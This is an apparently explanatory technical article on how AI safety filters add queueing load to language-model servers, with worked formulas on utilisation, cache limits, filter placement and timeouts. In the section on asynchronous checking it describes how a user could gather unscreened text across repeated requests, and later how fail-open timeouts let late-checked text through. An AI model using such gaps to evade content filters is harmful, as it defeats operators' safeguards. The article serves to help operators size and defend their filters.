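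Large pools can run this close to full load for two reasons. First, random changes in demand partly cancel out. As van Leeuwaarden and colleagues explain, if there were always a free server, the number of requests in progress would have a standard deviation of √a, where a is the load. For a load of 80 that is about 9, so the 20 spare servers cover a rise of more than two standard deviations. One server with a load of 0.8 has only 0.2 of a server to spare, while the standard deviation is 0.9. Staffing rules for large systems use this square root.

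Second, a queue in front of many servers moves quickly. When all 100 are busy, one of them finishes a request every S/100 on average, so a request with ten others ahead of it waits about a tenth of a service time.

In a pool, waiting rises later but more steeply. The filter raises the load from 80 to 99 servers' worth of work. This cuts the spare capacity from 20 servers to 1, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the share of requests that have to wait jumps from 2% to 88%. The mean wait increases about a thousandfold, compared with 29-fold on the single server. Another 1% of traffic would raise the mean wait from 1 service time to about 24. An operator of a large pool may therefore see no queue for months and get very little warning before a severe one.

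Close to full load, the pool behaves like one server working 100 times as fast. Li and Goldberg describe a proof that this holds for general arrivals and service times when the number of servers is fixed and utilisation approaches 100%. In the example, dividing the single-server wait by 100 gives 1.18S, close to the Erlang C figure of 1.04S.

For traffic burstier than a Poisson process, engineers often get a rough estimate of the wait by multiplying the Erlang C wait by Kingman's factor, (c_a² + c_s²)/2. Li and Goldberg cite results in which two queues have the same means and variances but very different mean waits. They also note that a popular textbook wrongly states Kingman's limit as if it held for any number of servers.

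The two tables also show the extremes of how a service can assign requests. A hundred servers with separate queues have the same waits as a single server, even if they are in the same building. A service that returns each conversation to the server that handled it before usually has waits between those in the two tables. Batching and memory shortages on language-model servers change the waits further.

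The calculation can be checked against measurements on real hardware by Zou and colleagues, who replayed samples of an hour of agent traffic on 32 servers, under a scheduler that usually returned a conversation to the same server. When the number of requests rose by 20%, from 30,000 to 36,000, the mean time in the queue rose by about 1.4 seconds. The mean was 0.65 seconds at 33,000 requests and presumably lower at 30,000, so the 20% increase in work more than tripled the wait. The extra work came from additional requests, but a filter with f at 20% would add a similar amount.

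### When work arrives faster than the servers can do it

Above 100% utilisation there is no steady wait to calculate, because the backlog keeps growing. Its growth is easy to predict. If utilisation is ρ for a time t, the servers receive ρt of work and complete t of it, so a request that arrives at the end waits about

(ρ − 1) · t.

If load stays at 105% of capacity for 30 minutes, the wait grows to 0.05 × 30, or 1.5 minutes. This doesn't depend on the size of the pool, and it hardly depends on variability, because the steady excess of work soon outweighs random fluctuations.

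Adding a filter can cause this overload by itself. If a pool is running at 85% of capacity, a filter that adds 23.7% to the load raises it to 105% of capacity. In a pool of 100, the mean wait without the filter would be 0.5% of a service time. With the filter, the wait grows by about 3 seconds every minute for as long as the traffic lasts.

The backlog also takes time to clear once demand falls. *A Survey of Parameter and State Estimation in Queues* (2020) gives Sq₀/(1 − ρ) as the approximate time for one server to clear a starting queue of q₀ requests that each take S. A backlog that causes a 1.5-minute wait takes 7.5 minutes to clear at 80% utilisation and 30 minutes at 95%, so a half-hour peak can cause an hour of delays.

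The same arithmetic shows why an operator in this position might want to switch the filter off. If traffic stays at its peak, the queue never clears with the filter running. Without the filter, utilisation drops back to 85%, the waiting requests need less work, and the queue clears in about 8 minutes.

### Average waits and long waits

Some users wait much longer than the mean. Kingman (1962), in *On Queues in Heavy Traffic*, proved that, under certain conditions, waits at a single server approach an exponential distribution as utilisation nears 100%. In an exponential distribution, about 1% of values are more than 4.6 times the mean, so if the mean wait is 10 seconds, about 1% of requests wait longer than 46 seconds.

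For the M/M/1 queue, the exact probability of waiting longer than t is ρe^(−(1−ρ)t/S). At 70% utilisation, the slowest 1% of requests wait more than 14 service times. The 23.7% filter raises this to more than 41 and raises the mean wait from 2.3 to 8.0. For the pool of 100 servers at 80% utilisation, the probability of waiting longer than t is Ce^(−c(1−ρ)t/S), and the filter raises the 99th percentile wait from 0.03 to 5.3 service times.

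At lower loads, the 99th percentile can be far more than 4.6 times the mean, because most requests don't wait and pull the average down. In a test on 32 servers, Zou and colleagues measured a mean time in the queue of 1.5 seconds under one scheduler and a 99th percentile of 28 seconds, 19 times as long. Under their own scheduler, the mean was 64 milliseconds and the 99th percentile was zero, so at most 1% of requests waited, but those that did must have waited at least 6 seconds on average. An operator who saw only the mean or only the 99th percentile would miss these long waits.

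### Steady load and short peaks

Every formula above except the one for overload describes a steady state, the average over a period long enough that the queue's initial length no longer matters. The M/M/1 queue approaches that state on a time scale of S/(1 − √ρ)². If requests take 10 seconds, this is 15 minutes at 80% utilisation and about five days with the 23.7% filter. A server whose traffic falls every night would therefore never reach the predicted wait of 118 service times. A pool of 100 settles faster, but still needs more than an hour at 99% utilisation. During a half-hour peak just below full load, actual waits will usually be shorter than the steady-state figure if the queue was short beforehand.

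The timeline of five requests near the start showed this effect on a small scale. Adding the filter raised utilisation from 80% to 96%, but the mean wait rose only from 2.4 to 3.2 seconds because the timeline covers 25 seconds, which is too short for a long queue to build up. With Poisson arrivals and identical service times, the long-run mean waits at those loads would be 8 and 58 seconds.

Averages over long periods cause the opposite error. A pool that runs at 105% of capacity for half an hour and 55% for the next half-hour has an hourly average of 80%. For 100 servers at a steady 80%, Erlang C predicts a wait of a thousandth of a service time, but in the first half-hour the wait climbs to 1.5 minutes. An operator checking whether a filter will cause queues should therefore multiply the utilisation in the busiest few minutes by 1 + f, because a calculation from the daily or hourly average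 can miss an overload completely.

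## How language-model servers depart from the textbook queue

The classical formulas assume that a server handles one request at a time and that the time each request takes doesn't depend on load. A language-model server handles many requests at once, takes longer on each as their number grows, and can run out of memory while its processors still have spare capacity. Utilisation still determines whether the queue stabilises, but an operator has to measure it differently.

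### Prefill, decode and the key-value cache

In prefill, the model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel. For each token it computes numbers called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. The server stores them in GPU memory, in the key-value cache. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole text for every token it generates.

In each decode step, the GPU reads the model's weights (its learned parameters) and the request's whole cache, then adds one more token's keys and values to the cache. The cache grows until the reply is complete, when the server frees all of it at once.

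With continuous batching, the server runs the model once per step for a whole batch of requests, which can mix decode tokens from some requests with chunks of newly arrived prompts. When one reply ends, a waiting request can take its place at the next step while the rest of the batch keeps running. A new request has to queue only if the batch is full or the cache has no room.

### Why requests slow down and memory runs out first

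Batching is efficient because the GPU reads the weights once per step, however many requests are in the batch. It still has to read every request's cache and process the new prompts, so a fuller batch makes each step longer.

Measurements on NVIDIA's A100 GPU give a rough idea of the effect. Ozbas and Bastopcu, whose model serves one request at a time, fitted about 12.6 milliseconds per token for Qwen3-8B. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference*, Nie, Si and Zhou (2026) tested a model of similar size with a full cache, which by their figures held about 98 requests. A typical step took 37.2 milliseconds. Each reply was about three times slower with the full cache, but the GPU produced about 33 times as many tokens per second.

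An operator who times one request on an idle batching server and uses that time as S in ρ = λS/c will overestimate utilisation many times over. The correct utilisation is ρ = λ/μ, where μ is the highest rate at which the server can complete requests with a full batch. Users also notice load earlier than the textbook predicts, because replies slow down before any request has to queue.

Memory can limit the batch long before arithmetic does. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) studied a GPU that has 94 GB of memory and can do about 214 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read one byte. In decode, each two-byte weight needs only two operations per request, so keeping the arithmetic units fully occupied would take a batch of about 214 requests. Qwen3-32B's weights take up about 64 GB, and its cache needs 256 KB per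 token. At 16,384 tokens per request, no more than six requests fit in the remaining 30 GB. At 500 tokens per request, about 230 would fit, so memory and arithmetic would reach their limits at roughly the same batch size.

### Why a GPU that reports 100% may have capacity left

NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of time in which at least one kernel, a program on the GPU, was running. A single request in decode can keep kernels running almost continuously, so utilisation can be near 100% whether the batch holds one request or a hundred. *Workload Autoscaling*, a guide to the open-source serving system llm-d, calls utilisation an unreliable signal for this reason. *Save on GPUs*, by the Google engineers Pendleton and Oliveira (2024), reports their load tests, in which GPU utilisation kept rising while the time per token was falling, so the autoscaler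 kept adding servers.

More detailed counters can have the opposite problem and understate load. Siavashi and colleagues measured the throughput of the GPU's compute units as a percentage of peak. For the same operation, it was about 97% when the model processed a fresh prompt and about 9% when nearly all of the prompt was already in the cache. In decode with small batches, it was between 6.5% and 12.7% for the main matrix operations, because the GPU spends most of each step reading memory. A server whose cache is full of long conversations could therefore be at ρ = 1 while the counter shows 10%.

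Production data show the same mismatch. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two weeks of traffic on an AI-agent platform with more than 10,000 GPUs. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, but GPU utilisation fell only from 74.8% to 61.4%. If GPU utilisation measured ρ, it would have fallen to about 13%, assuming requests were of similar size and the platform kept the same GPUs in service.

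### The limit set by cache memory

Nie and colleagues derive μ from the amount of cache that requests occupy and for how long. Suppose that a prompt has s tokens, the reply has o tokens, and the server reads prompts in chunks of ŝ tokens. Adding up the tokens in the request's cache at every step gives its total cache use:

g = s(1 + s/ŝ)/2 + so + o(o + 1)/2.

The first term covers prefill and the other two cover decode. If the cache holds M tokens, the GPU can supply at most M of these token-steps per step. With steps of b seconds and an average request that needs E[g],

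μ = M / (b · E[g]).

If λ is above μ, the backlog grows without limit under any scheduling policy. The queue settles if

λ < μ(1 − δ),

where δ is the largest possible request as a fraction of M. The server may have to leave that much cache empty because the next request doesn't fit.

The proof assumes that every step takes the same time, that request lengths are independent draws from one distribution, and that the server admits the next request whenever it fits. It also assumes that moving cache to ordinary memory during an overflow takes no time. Treating step time as constant is a fair approximation near full load, since over 80% of batches took nearly the same time in the traces Nie and colleagues checked.

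The formula was tested on Llama-3-8B running in vLLM, with M at 131,000 tokens and chunks of 512 tokens. In one test, prompt and reply lengths were each spread evenly from 10 to 1,600 tokens. E[g] was about 1.08 million token-steps, which gives a predicted μ of 3.26 requests per second, and the GPU completed 3.39. δ was 2.4%, so the two conditions nearly coincide. Across the other single-GPU tests, including one on a public set of long documents and questions, the error ranged from 2% to 8%. With eight GPUs it was 3%.

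These errors are small enough for planning purchases but too large for running a server close to its limit. When prompts were twice as long as replies, the formula predicted a capacity of 3.96 requests per second, but the GPU handled only 3.65, so an operator who filled the server to 95% of its predicted capacity would have overloaded it. In the tests, the queue usually stayed at five or below at 3 requests per second, which was 89% of measured capacity, and grew steadily at 5 per second. Nie and colleagues report no rate in between, so the experiments provide little evidence about waits just below saturation.

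### Why no scheduler can rescue an overloaded cache

Dong and Cao (2026), in *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees*, prove a similar limit by counting token-steps. They ignore the work of prefill, so a request needs at least w = so + o(o + 1)/2 token-steps. Over T steps the cache supplies at most MT, while new requests need λE[w]T on average, where λ is counted per step. If λE[w] is greater than M, the shortfall grows with every step. Each unfinished request can account for only a limited part of the shortfall, so the number of unfinished requests must grow too, and latency with it. Reordering requests can't reduce the token-steps they need. The proof doesn't cover rejecting requests, shortening replies or adding GPUs.

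One proposed scheduler limits how many requests may start at each step, so that many caches don't grow at the same time. If reply lengths are known in advance, the queue is stable as long as the scheduler can start requests faster than they arrive without exceeding the memory limit M. Otherwise, the cache can overflow. The scheduler then evicts the newest requests, which must start again later, so the server repeats some work when capacity is already short.

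In the main simulation, the cache held 16,492 tokens, the paper's figure for Llama 2 70B on two A100s. Prompts had 10 tokens and replies had 20, 40 or 60, with an average of five requests of each reply length arriving per step. That load needs 20,300 token-steps per step, or 123% of capacity. The new scheduler had lower latency and higher throughput than the three policies it was compared with, but by the paper's own theorem none of the four could have kept latency bounded at that load. The simulation therefore compares the policies under overload and doesn't test the stability guarantee. On 50,000 real chatbot conversations, simulated at 10 and 50 requests per second, the new scheduler's advantage was smaller.

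### How longer reasoning uses up capacity

The o² term makes cache use grow faster than reply length, because each extra token both enlarges the cache and prolongs its use. With an 800-token prompt, doubling the reply from 800 to 1,600 tokens multiplies cache use by about 2.7.

Ozbas and Bastopcu choose reasoning lengths using the M/G/1 queue, the model behind the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, in which requests follow a Poisson process and the server handles one at a time. They also assume that service time rises linearly with the number of reasoning tokens. They fitted accuracy and service time on six sets of test questions, then simulated 10,000 questions arriving every 10 seconds on average. With the weight they gave to accuracy, the best policy used about 340 reasoning tokens for two of the sets, 30 for a third and none for the other three.

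Their fitted values give a mean wait of about 0.5 seconds under this policy, at 17% utilisation. Giving every question 500 tokens raises utilisation to 64% and the wait to 5.8 seconds, and at about 780 tokens the queue never reaches a steady state. These numbers apply only to a server that doesn't batch. At about 800 tokens per reply, such a server completes one request every 10 seconds, whereas the batching server in Nie and colleagues' test completed more than three per second.

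### What a filter on the same GPU takes away

A filter can share a GPU with the model, either as an extra request to that model or as a second model loaded beside it.

A safety check that runs as an extra request takes a batch slot and some cache. If the user's prompt and the reply have 800 tokens each, the original request needs about 961,000 token-steps of cache by Nie and colleagues' formula. A check that reads all 1,600 tokens and answers with one needs about 4,900, or 0.5% of that, because it holds its cache for only a few steps. A check that first reasons for 250 tokens needs about 435,000, or 45%. At 37.2 milliseconds per step, the reasoning check also holds its slot for about 9 seconds, so two such checks per second would occupy 19 slots on average.

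The 0.5% figure understates the effect of the short check because the formula ignores the computation needed to read the text. This computation, called prefill, slows the other requests in the batch. Google Cloud's *Best practices for autoscaling large language model (LLM) inference workloads with GPUs* attributes the higher latency of larger batches to prefill interrupting decode.

A second model takes up memory even when idle. Loading a 4-billion-parameter guard model next to Qwen3-32B on the 94 GB GPU would use about 8 GB and cut the space for the cache from 30 GB to 22 GB. If reading memory determines the length of a step, the highest completion rate falls by about 20%, equivalent to an f of 25%. The loss would be smaller with shorter texts, where arithmetic is the limit. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which two large models share eight GPUs and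 the second takes a third of the memory.

Schedulers that place jobs by GPU utilisation can miss this effect. Most GPU schedulers use such metrics to decide which jobs share a GPU, according to *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025).

### Finding the saturation point with the filter off and on

No metric directly measures ρ on a batching server, but several can serve as proxies. Queue length stays near zero until the batch is full, then responds quickly to load. Batch size and cache occupancy give earlier warning. Google Cloud cautions against using total GPU memory for this, because vLLM reserves its memory in advance and the figure doesn't fall when traffic does. Time to first token includes both queueing and prefill time, so it is comparable only between prompts of similar length with similar amounts already cached.

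To convert these into a utilisation, the operator needs μ, which requires a load test. Pendleton and Oliveira define the saturation point as the load at which throughput stops growing and only latency grows. The test extends the replay used to measure f by raising the load in steps:

1. Record real traffic, including prompt lengths, reply lengths and the order of turns in each conversation. During the replay, force each reply to its recorded length so that both runs contain the same work.
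2. With the filter off, raise the arrival rate in steps. Hold each step for several times the duration of a long request, and ignore the start and end of the run. Nie and colleagues discarded the first and last 1,000 requests.
3. Log completions per second, queue length, cache occupancy, time to first token and time per output token.
4. Find the rate at which completions level off and the queue grows throughout the step. Repeat with smaller increments around that point. The highest completion rate is μ₀.
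5. Repeat with the filter in shadow deployment to find μ₁, and calculate f from the two rates as before.
6. Run at about 90% of μ₁ for an hour or more, and check that the queue doesn't drift upwards.

If completions level off at 3.4 per second without the filter and 3.1 with it, f is about 10%. At 2.8 requests per second, utilisation is then 82% without the filter and 90% with it. If replies become unacceptably slow before saturation, the operator should also compare the highest request rates that meet the latency target with and without the filter, since the filter may lower this rate by more than it lowers the service rate μ.

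The replay has to preserve whole conversations because the work a request needs depends heavily on how much of its prompt is cached. In the production trace of Zou and colleagues, 80.6% of requests reused at least 90% of their prompt from the cache, while 8.3% reused less than 5%. Reuse fell during part of the morning rise in traffic, when more conversations were new, so the average request needed more work as arrivals increased. A μ measured on afternoon traffic would be too high for that part of the morning.

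### How rate limits turn a queue into rejections

Many services cap the queue or the number of requests a customer may send. Overload then produces error messages, and accepted requests may still be fast. If ρ is above 1, the service has to reject at least 1 − 1/ρ of the work, which is about 5% when a filter pushes a pool to 105% of capacity, as in the earlier example.

*Simple is Better* (2026) reports that when arrivals approach a cluster's capacity, Alibaba's Bailian service commonly sends requests to a less busy cluster or, for non-critical uses such as chat, rejects them. An operator who looks only at the waiting times of completed requests could conclude that a filter had no effect. The load test and the production logs should therefore count rejected requests, and the arrival rate should include them.

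### How busy production services are

The evidence from production is mixed and depends on the kind of service. Rarely used models leave their GPUs idle for long periods. Shi and colleagues analysed a week of traffic on 1,100 GPUs and found that 48% of GPU time fell in idle gaps, counted from one minute after a service's last request. They estimate that the operator could have lent 38% of GPU time to other work. But they had selected services with very little traffic on a reference day, so the result is not evidence about popular models. *C2CServe* (2026) reports that the median active model in a three-week trace of 89 Alibaba models was idle for 96% of the hours observed, though this figure gives every model equal weight regardless of size or use.

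Busy services come much closer to full load, but only for part of the day. Zou and colleagues say that a cluster for AI agents can have much of its capacity idle off-peak and most of its servers saturated at the peak. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, requests fall at night to 17.6% of their weekday level. Even if that platform were full on weekdays, it would be at about 18% of capacity at night with the same GPUs and similar requests. Bailian reroutes and rejects requests, which is further evidence that popular services sometimes reach capacity.

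Traffic also varies from second to second. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.48 billion requests on a global marketplace for AI models. The busiest 5% of seconds carried about 9.5% to 18% of an hour's requests, depending on the type of model and the time of day. Part of this is due to chance. If requests arrived independently at random at 35 per second, roughly the average for each of the four groups of models, the busiest 5% of seconds would carry about 7%. Traffic fluctuated least from second to second around midday and most late at night, which suggests that the busiest hours are smoother than the quiet ones.

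*TokenScale* (2025) finds bursts in the number of input tokens as well as requests, and reports that spare servers alone don't absorb them. A run of long prompts can therefore increase the load on both the model and a filter that reads everything, even if the request rate is flat.

The larger peaks are easier to foresee. *WarmServe* (2025) examined the highest load in each five-minute window of four production traces and found a regular pattern in all of them. An operator with similar traffic can estimate, days ahead, when a filter will push the service past saturation, and has time to add servers before the queue forms.

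## Choosing where the filter runs

The same filter can cause a long queue or almost none, depending on which servers run it and whether the user has to wait for its result. The table compares four placements.

| Placement | Work on the model's servers | What the user waits for | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the model's own servers | Rises by f | The check and a longer queue for the model | Covers content before delivery |
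| In a separate pool, before or after the model | Unchanged | Both queues and both services in turn | Covers content before delivery |
| In parallel with generation | Unchanged if the filter has its own servers | The slower of the two | Covers content before delivery, but the model has already started work |
| Asynchronous, after delivery starts | Unchanged if the filter has its own servers | The model only | Stops only what follows the verdict |

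The choice of servers and the choice of timing are separate, so a parallel or asynchronous check can run on either kind of server.

### A separate pool can become the bottleneck

With a separate filter pool, every request passes through two queues. Suppose 100 model servers each take 10 seconds per request, so together they can complete 10 requests per second. Two filter servers each take 0.25 seconds per check, so together they can complete 8 checks per second. If arrivals are Poisson and service times are exponential, requests also leave the filter as a Poisson process, as Paul Burke proved in 1956. The operator can therefore calculate the two waits separately and add them.

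| Requests per second | Filter utilisation | Wait at the filter | Model utilisation | Wait at the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.5% | 0.16 s | 50% | under 0.01 s |
| 7 | 87.5% | 0.8 s | 70% | under 0.01 s |
| 7.8 | 97.5% | 4.8 s | 78% | under 0.01 s |
| 8.4 | 105% | grows by 3 s per minute | 80% | 0.01 s |

Nearly all the waiting happens at the filter, which has the higher utilisation. When 8.4 requests arrive per second, the filter passes on only 8, so the model's utilisation never rises above 80%. An operator who watches only the model's servers would see spare capacity while users' waits keep growing.

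A third filter server would cut the wait at 7.8 requests per second from 4.8 seconds to 0.1 seconds. Even if it cost as much as a model server, it would raise the total cost by only 1%.

Queueing delay depends on pool size as well as utilisation. The two filter servers cause a wait of 0.16 seconds when they are 62.5% busy, while the 100 model servers would have to be almost 90% busy to cause the same wait. A small filter pool therefore needs a lower target utilisation than the large model pool.

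The same check could instead run on the model's servers, where it would add 2.5% to their work. At 7.8 requests per second, their utilisation would rise from 78% to 80%, and the wait would be about 0.01 seconds because the filter would use spare capacity on those servers. At 9.8 requests per second, the model alone uses 98% of the servers' total capacity, and adding the filter would push the load past 100%. Three separate filter servers could handle that traffic and leave the model's servers at 98%.

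### When the filter has its own rate limit

Customers who rent a filter from a cloud provider may encounter this bottleneck as a rate limit. AWS's *Quotas* lists a default limit of 1,500 calls per minute for one of Amazon's guardrail interfaces, and warns that the service may reject a sudden burst even if the minute's total is within the limit. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025) reports that the limit for another interface doubled from 25 calls per second to 50.

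AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* gives an illustrative scenario in which a filter works well in a pilot with two developers, but the service begins rejecting requests when 15 start coding at once. The filter checks the reply every 50 characters, so a function of 5,000 characters needs 100 checks. The article puts the total at 1,500 checks per second, which would require each developer to receive a complete function every second. If the model instead writes 50 tokens, or about 200 characters, per second for each developer, the total is 60 checks per second, which would still exceed the 50 direct calls per second that AWS announced in 2025.

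AWS recommends checking every 1,000 characters instead, which cuts the number of checks by a factor of 20 and still covers the whole reply. For customers mainly worried about malicious prompts, it also suggests checking only the user's input and then calling the model with no filter attached, which leaves the reply unscreened. The scenario is invented, not a recorded bypass, but AWS is recommending less screening partly to relieve the load that screening creates.

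### Checking while the model works

An input filter can run at the same time as the model. If the filter takes F seconds, including any wait, and the model takes G seconds to produce its first token, the user waits F + G when they run in sequence and the larger of F and G when they run in parallel. If the filter takes 0.25 seconds and the model takes 0.4, running them in parallel cuts the user's wait from 0.65 seconds to 0.4.

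The saving is smaller when times vary, because either branch may be the slow one. If both times are exponential with a mean of 0.4 seconds, the user waits an average of 0.6 seconds in parallel and 0.8 in sequence. Parallel checking also can't remove the delay from a saturated filter. At 7.8 requests per second in the table above, the filter takes about 5.1 seconds including queueing, so the user waits at least that long for the first token.

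Running the check in parallel doesn't reduce total work either. The processors do the same work for an approved prompt and more for a blocked one, because the model has already begun to answer it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore recommends running the check first when starting the model would be too costly or risky, and in parallel when low latency matters more. OpenAI's software for building agents runs the check in parallel by default.

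An output filter can overlap with generation too, checking one part of the reply while the model writes the next. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, Azure OpenAI does this by default, collecting text in a buffer, checking it, and releasing it in chunks. Amazon Bedrock's default mode works the same way.

Chunk size determines how soon the user sees any text. A 4,000-character reply takes 20 seconds to write at 200 characters per second. With 1,000-character chunks, the first text appears after 5 seconds plus the time for one scan. With 50-character chunks, it appears after a quarter of a second plus one scan, but the filter runs 80 scans instead of 4. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives 50 characters as the default interval for Bedrock agents.

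If each scan takes less time than the model needs to write the next chunk, the filter delays the end of the reply by only one scan. Microsoft estimates that its guardrails add 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they run, which is less than the quarter of a second the model takes to write a 50-character chunk. If a queue at the filter stretched each scan to half a second and the scans ran one after another, the 20-second reply would take 40 seconds.

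### Sending text before the verdict

Azure's asynchronous mode guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of policy-violating content, and the stream then stops. In 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* listed this mode as a preview for customers with special approval. Microsoft now offers the mode to all customers but still describes it as a trade-off against safety.

In Microsoft's sample log of a request for a song's lyrics, the verdict that stops the reply covers characters 65 to 1,056. Nearly 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words, could have reached the screen by then.

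Amazon Bedrock lets customers choose between two modes with a single setting. AWS warns that the asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information such as personal details. Its guide also sets no limit like Azure's on how much text may get through before the filter reacts.

OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, which it says keeps latency low while still letting it intervene if the tool finds unsafe content. However, the tool blocks unsafe images and Sora 2 videos in real time.

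Asynchronous checking takes the filter's delay away from the user, but the filter still has to do the same work. If it runs on the model's servers, it still lengthens the model's queue, so an operator whose servers are almost full gains little by switching modes. If it runs in its own pool, congestion there no longer delays the reply and instead increases the amount of text that users see unchecked. For a model that writes v characters per second, that amount is about

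v × (waiting time at the filter + time for the check).

Suppose the two filter servers in the earlier example check the opening of each reply while the reply streams to the user. At 200 characters per second, the user sees about 80 characters before the verdict when 5 requests arrive per second, and about 1,000 when 7.8 arrive. A service that promises to limit how many unchecked characters users see has to pause the stream whenever the filter falls too far behind, which brings back the delay under heavy load.

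Some developers choose this mode because of delay. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a popular programming toolkit, lists switching to Azure's asynchronous filter as a user-reported fix for responses that stream slowly in large chunks. This supports the idea that people weaken inline checks to save time. But the page is weak evidence that queues are the reason, because buffering makes text arrive in chunks even when the servers are idle.

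### A sound trade or a partial bypass

With asynchronous checking, the filter still examines the entire reply. It can cut off a long set of dangerous instructions near the beginning, and the operator gets a record of the violation and can suspend the account. Without this option, a developer who finds the inline filter too slow might remove it altogether. Microsoft suggests asynchronous checking for internal development tools and creative writing assistants if the application can remove text it has already displayed.

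The case against streaming text before the filter has checked it is that users can read harmful content before it is removed. Removal also depends on the customer's application, and someone who connects to the model with their own program can save every token as it arrives. They can also ask for the next part after each interruption. If each attempt yields 1,000 characters, five well-chosen requests could produce a 5,000-character document, unless the operator blocks the account first. Some harmful content, such as a password or a home address, fits on one line, so the user may have all of it before the filter reacts.

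Asynchronous checking is a reasonable tradeoff when the harm requires a long text, the operator controls the display, and the filter keeps up with the model. It partly bypasses the filter when a few lines can do the damage or when the recipient is the person the filter is meant to stop. Text that reaches the user before it is checked counts toward the unscreened share, even though the filter checks it later.

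Operators can measure this exposure. Azure's asynchronous stream includes a "check_offset", the position up to which the filter has finished checking. The application can log how far that position is behind the end of the text it has received, both on average and for replies that the filter later stops. A gap that widens at busy times suggests that the filter is short of capacity.

An operator can also delay only the riskier traffic. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may delay streaming for a user who appears to be violating its policies, and that user sees no text if the additional check fails. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes extra checks on some requests in those two fields, which can slow replies. Most users avoid the delay, but the protection depends on the first classifier recognising which requests are risky. As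 an exception, OpenAI says that organisations whose data it does not retain may receive an error for a suspicious request partway through a stream.

### Actions that can't be undone

AI agents call tools that run commands, send messages or cancel orders, and a filter verdict that arrives after the action may be useless. This can also happen when the filter runs in parallel with the model. In OpenAI's agent software, the model may already have used tools by the time a parallel input filter blocks the prompt, so a check that finishes in time to block the reply can still be too late to prevent the action.

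OpenAI advises developers of cybersecurity agents to check each sensitive tool call before it runs, pause for human approval if the action is ambiguous or high-risk, and refuse the call if the review times out. In OpenAI's software, input filters run only for the first agent in a chain and output filters only for the agent that writes the final answer, so the tool calls in between need their own checks.

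Microsoft offers previews of checks on tool calls and on the data that tools return. An agent's filter settings replace those of its underlying model, so tool calls go unscreened if the agent's settings cover only the user's input and the final output. In November 2026, AWS announced a preview that checks tool calls for security threats. According to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026), the application can then stop the call, ask the user to confirm it, or log it, though logging alone doesn't prevent harm.

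Checking every step of an agent's reasoning would add a lot of work. AWS recommends skipping the reasoning and checking only the user's request, the final answer, and tools that write files or run code. That list suits a coding assistant, but an agent that can send email or make payments needs checks on those tools too.

Inline checks on actions usually add little delay. Microsoft estimates 50 to 100 milliseconds per check, so checking 20 tool calls adds 1 to 2 seconds to a task that may take minutes, and the checks don't interrupt text the user is reading. But if the filter pool is too small and queueing makes each check take 5 seconds, the same 20 checks add 100 seconds. An operator who adds agents to a service should therefore size the filter pool by the number of tool calls as well as the number of user requests.

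## Setting the time limit and deciding what happens when a check is late

Under a fail-open rule, delay alone can disable a filter that is working properly. The gateway, which passes text between the user, the filter and the model, starts a timer when it sends text to be checked. If the time runs out before the filter returns a result, the gateway delivers the text unscreened.

### How often a check is late

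Let μ be the number of checks per second that the filter can finish, ρ its utilisation and T the time limit. For one server with Poisson arrivals and exponential check times, the probability that a check is late is

P(late) = e^(−μ(1−ρ)T).

The time limit covers both the wait and the check itself. The probability that n checks are ahead of a new one is (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, and in that case n + 1 checks, including the new one, must finish before its verdict arrives. Over all values of n, the total time has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/(μ(1 − ρ)), where μ(1 − ρ) is the filter's spare capacity. For example, a filter that can finish 20 checks per second and receives 18 has a spare capacity of 2 per second.

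The table shows the share of late checks when a check takes 50 milliseconds on average and the limit is 500 milliseconds. The last column uses the corresponding formula for ten servers with a shared queue.

| Filter utilisation | One server, finishes every check | One server, cancels late checks | Ten servers, finish every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.3% | under 0.01% |
| 70% | 5% | 1.5% | under 0.01% |
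| 90% | 37% | 5.5% | 0.03% |
| 95% | 61% | 7.2% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 90% | 8.7% | 39% |

Even with a time limit of ten times the average processing time, more than a third of checks are late on one server at 90% utilisation. With ten servers at the same utilisation, almost no checks are late, but the share of late checks rises quickly between 95% and 99% utilisation.

These figures depend on how much check times vary. If every check took exactly 50 milliseconds, one server would be late on fewer checks, about 0.2% at 70% utilisation and 14% at 90%. Bursty arrivals would make more checks late.

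Calculating from average daily utilisation underestimates late checks, just as it underestimates long waits. Suppose a single-server filter runs at 50% utilisation for 20 hours and at 90% for the other four. At the average utilisation of 57%, the formula gives 1.3% of checks as late. With a fail-open rule, about 10% of requests actually go unscreened, and about 95% of those fall in the four busy hours.

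The more checks a task needs, the more likely it is that at least one will be late. If each check has a 0.7% chance of being late, an agent that makes 20 tool calls has a 13% chance of at least one late check, and a streamed reply that needs 80 scans has a 42% chance. Both figures assume the checks are independent. Late checks tend to cluster, so the true chances are somewhat lower.

### Cancelling late checks and retrying them

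When the timer runs out, the gateway stops waiting, but the filter may keep running a check whose result will not be used. This delays the checks queued behind it and makes some of them late too. To prevent this, the gateway has to cancel the check on the filter's server, because closing its own connection may leave the check running or in the queue.

If p is the late share without cancellation, and the server drops every check as soon as its time runs out, the late share becomes

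(1 − ρ)p / (1 − ρp).

At 90% utilisation, cancelling late checks lowers the share of checks that are late from 37% to 5.5%. Cancellation doesn't screen the late text, but it keeps one late check from making others late.

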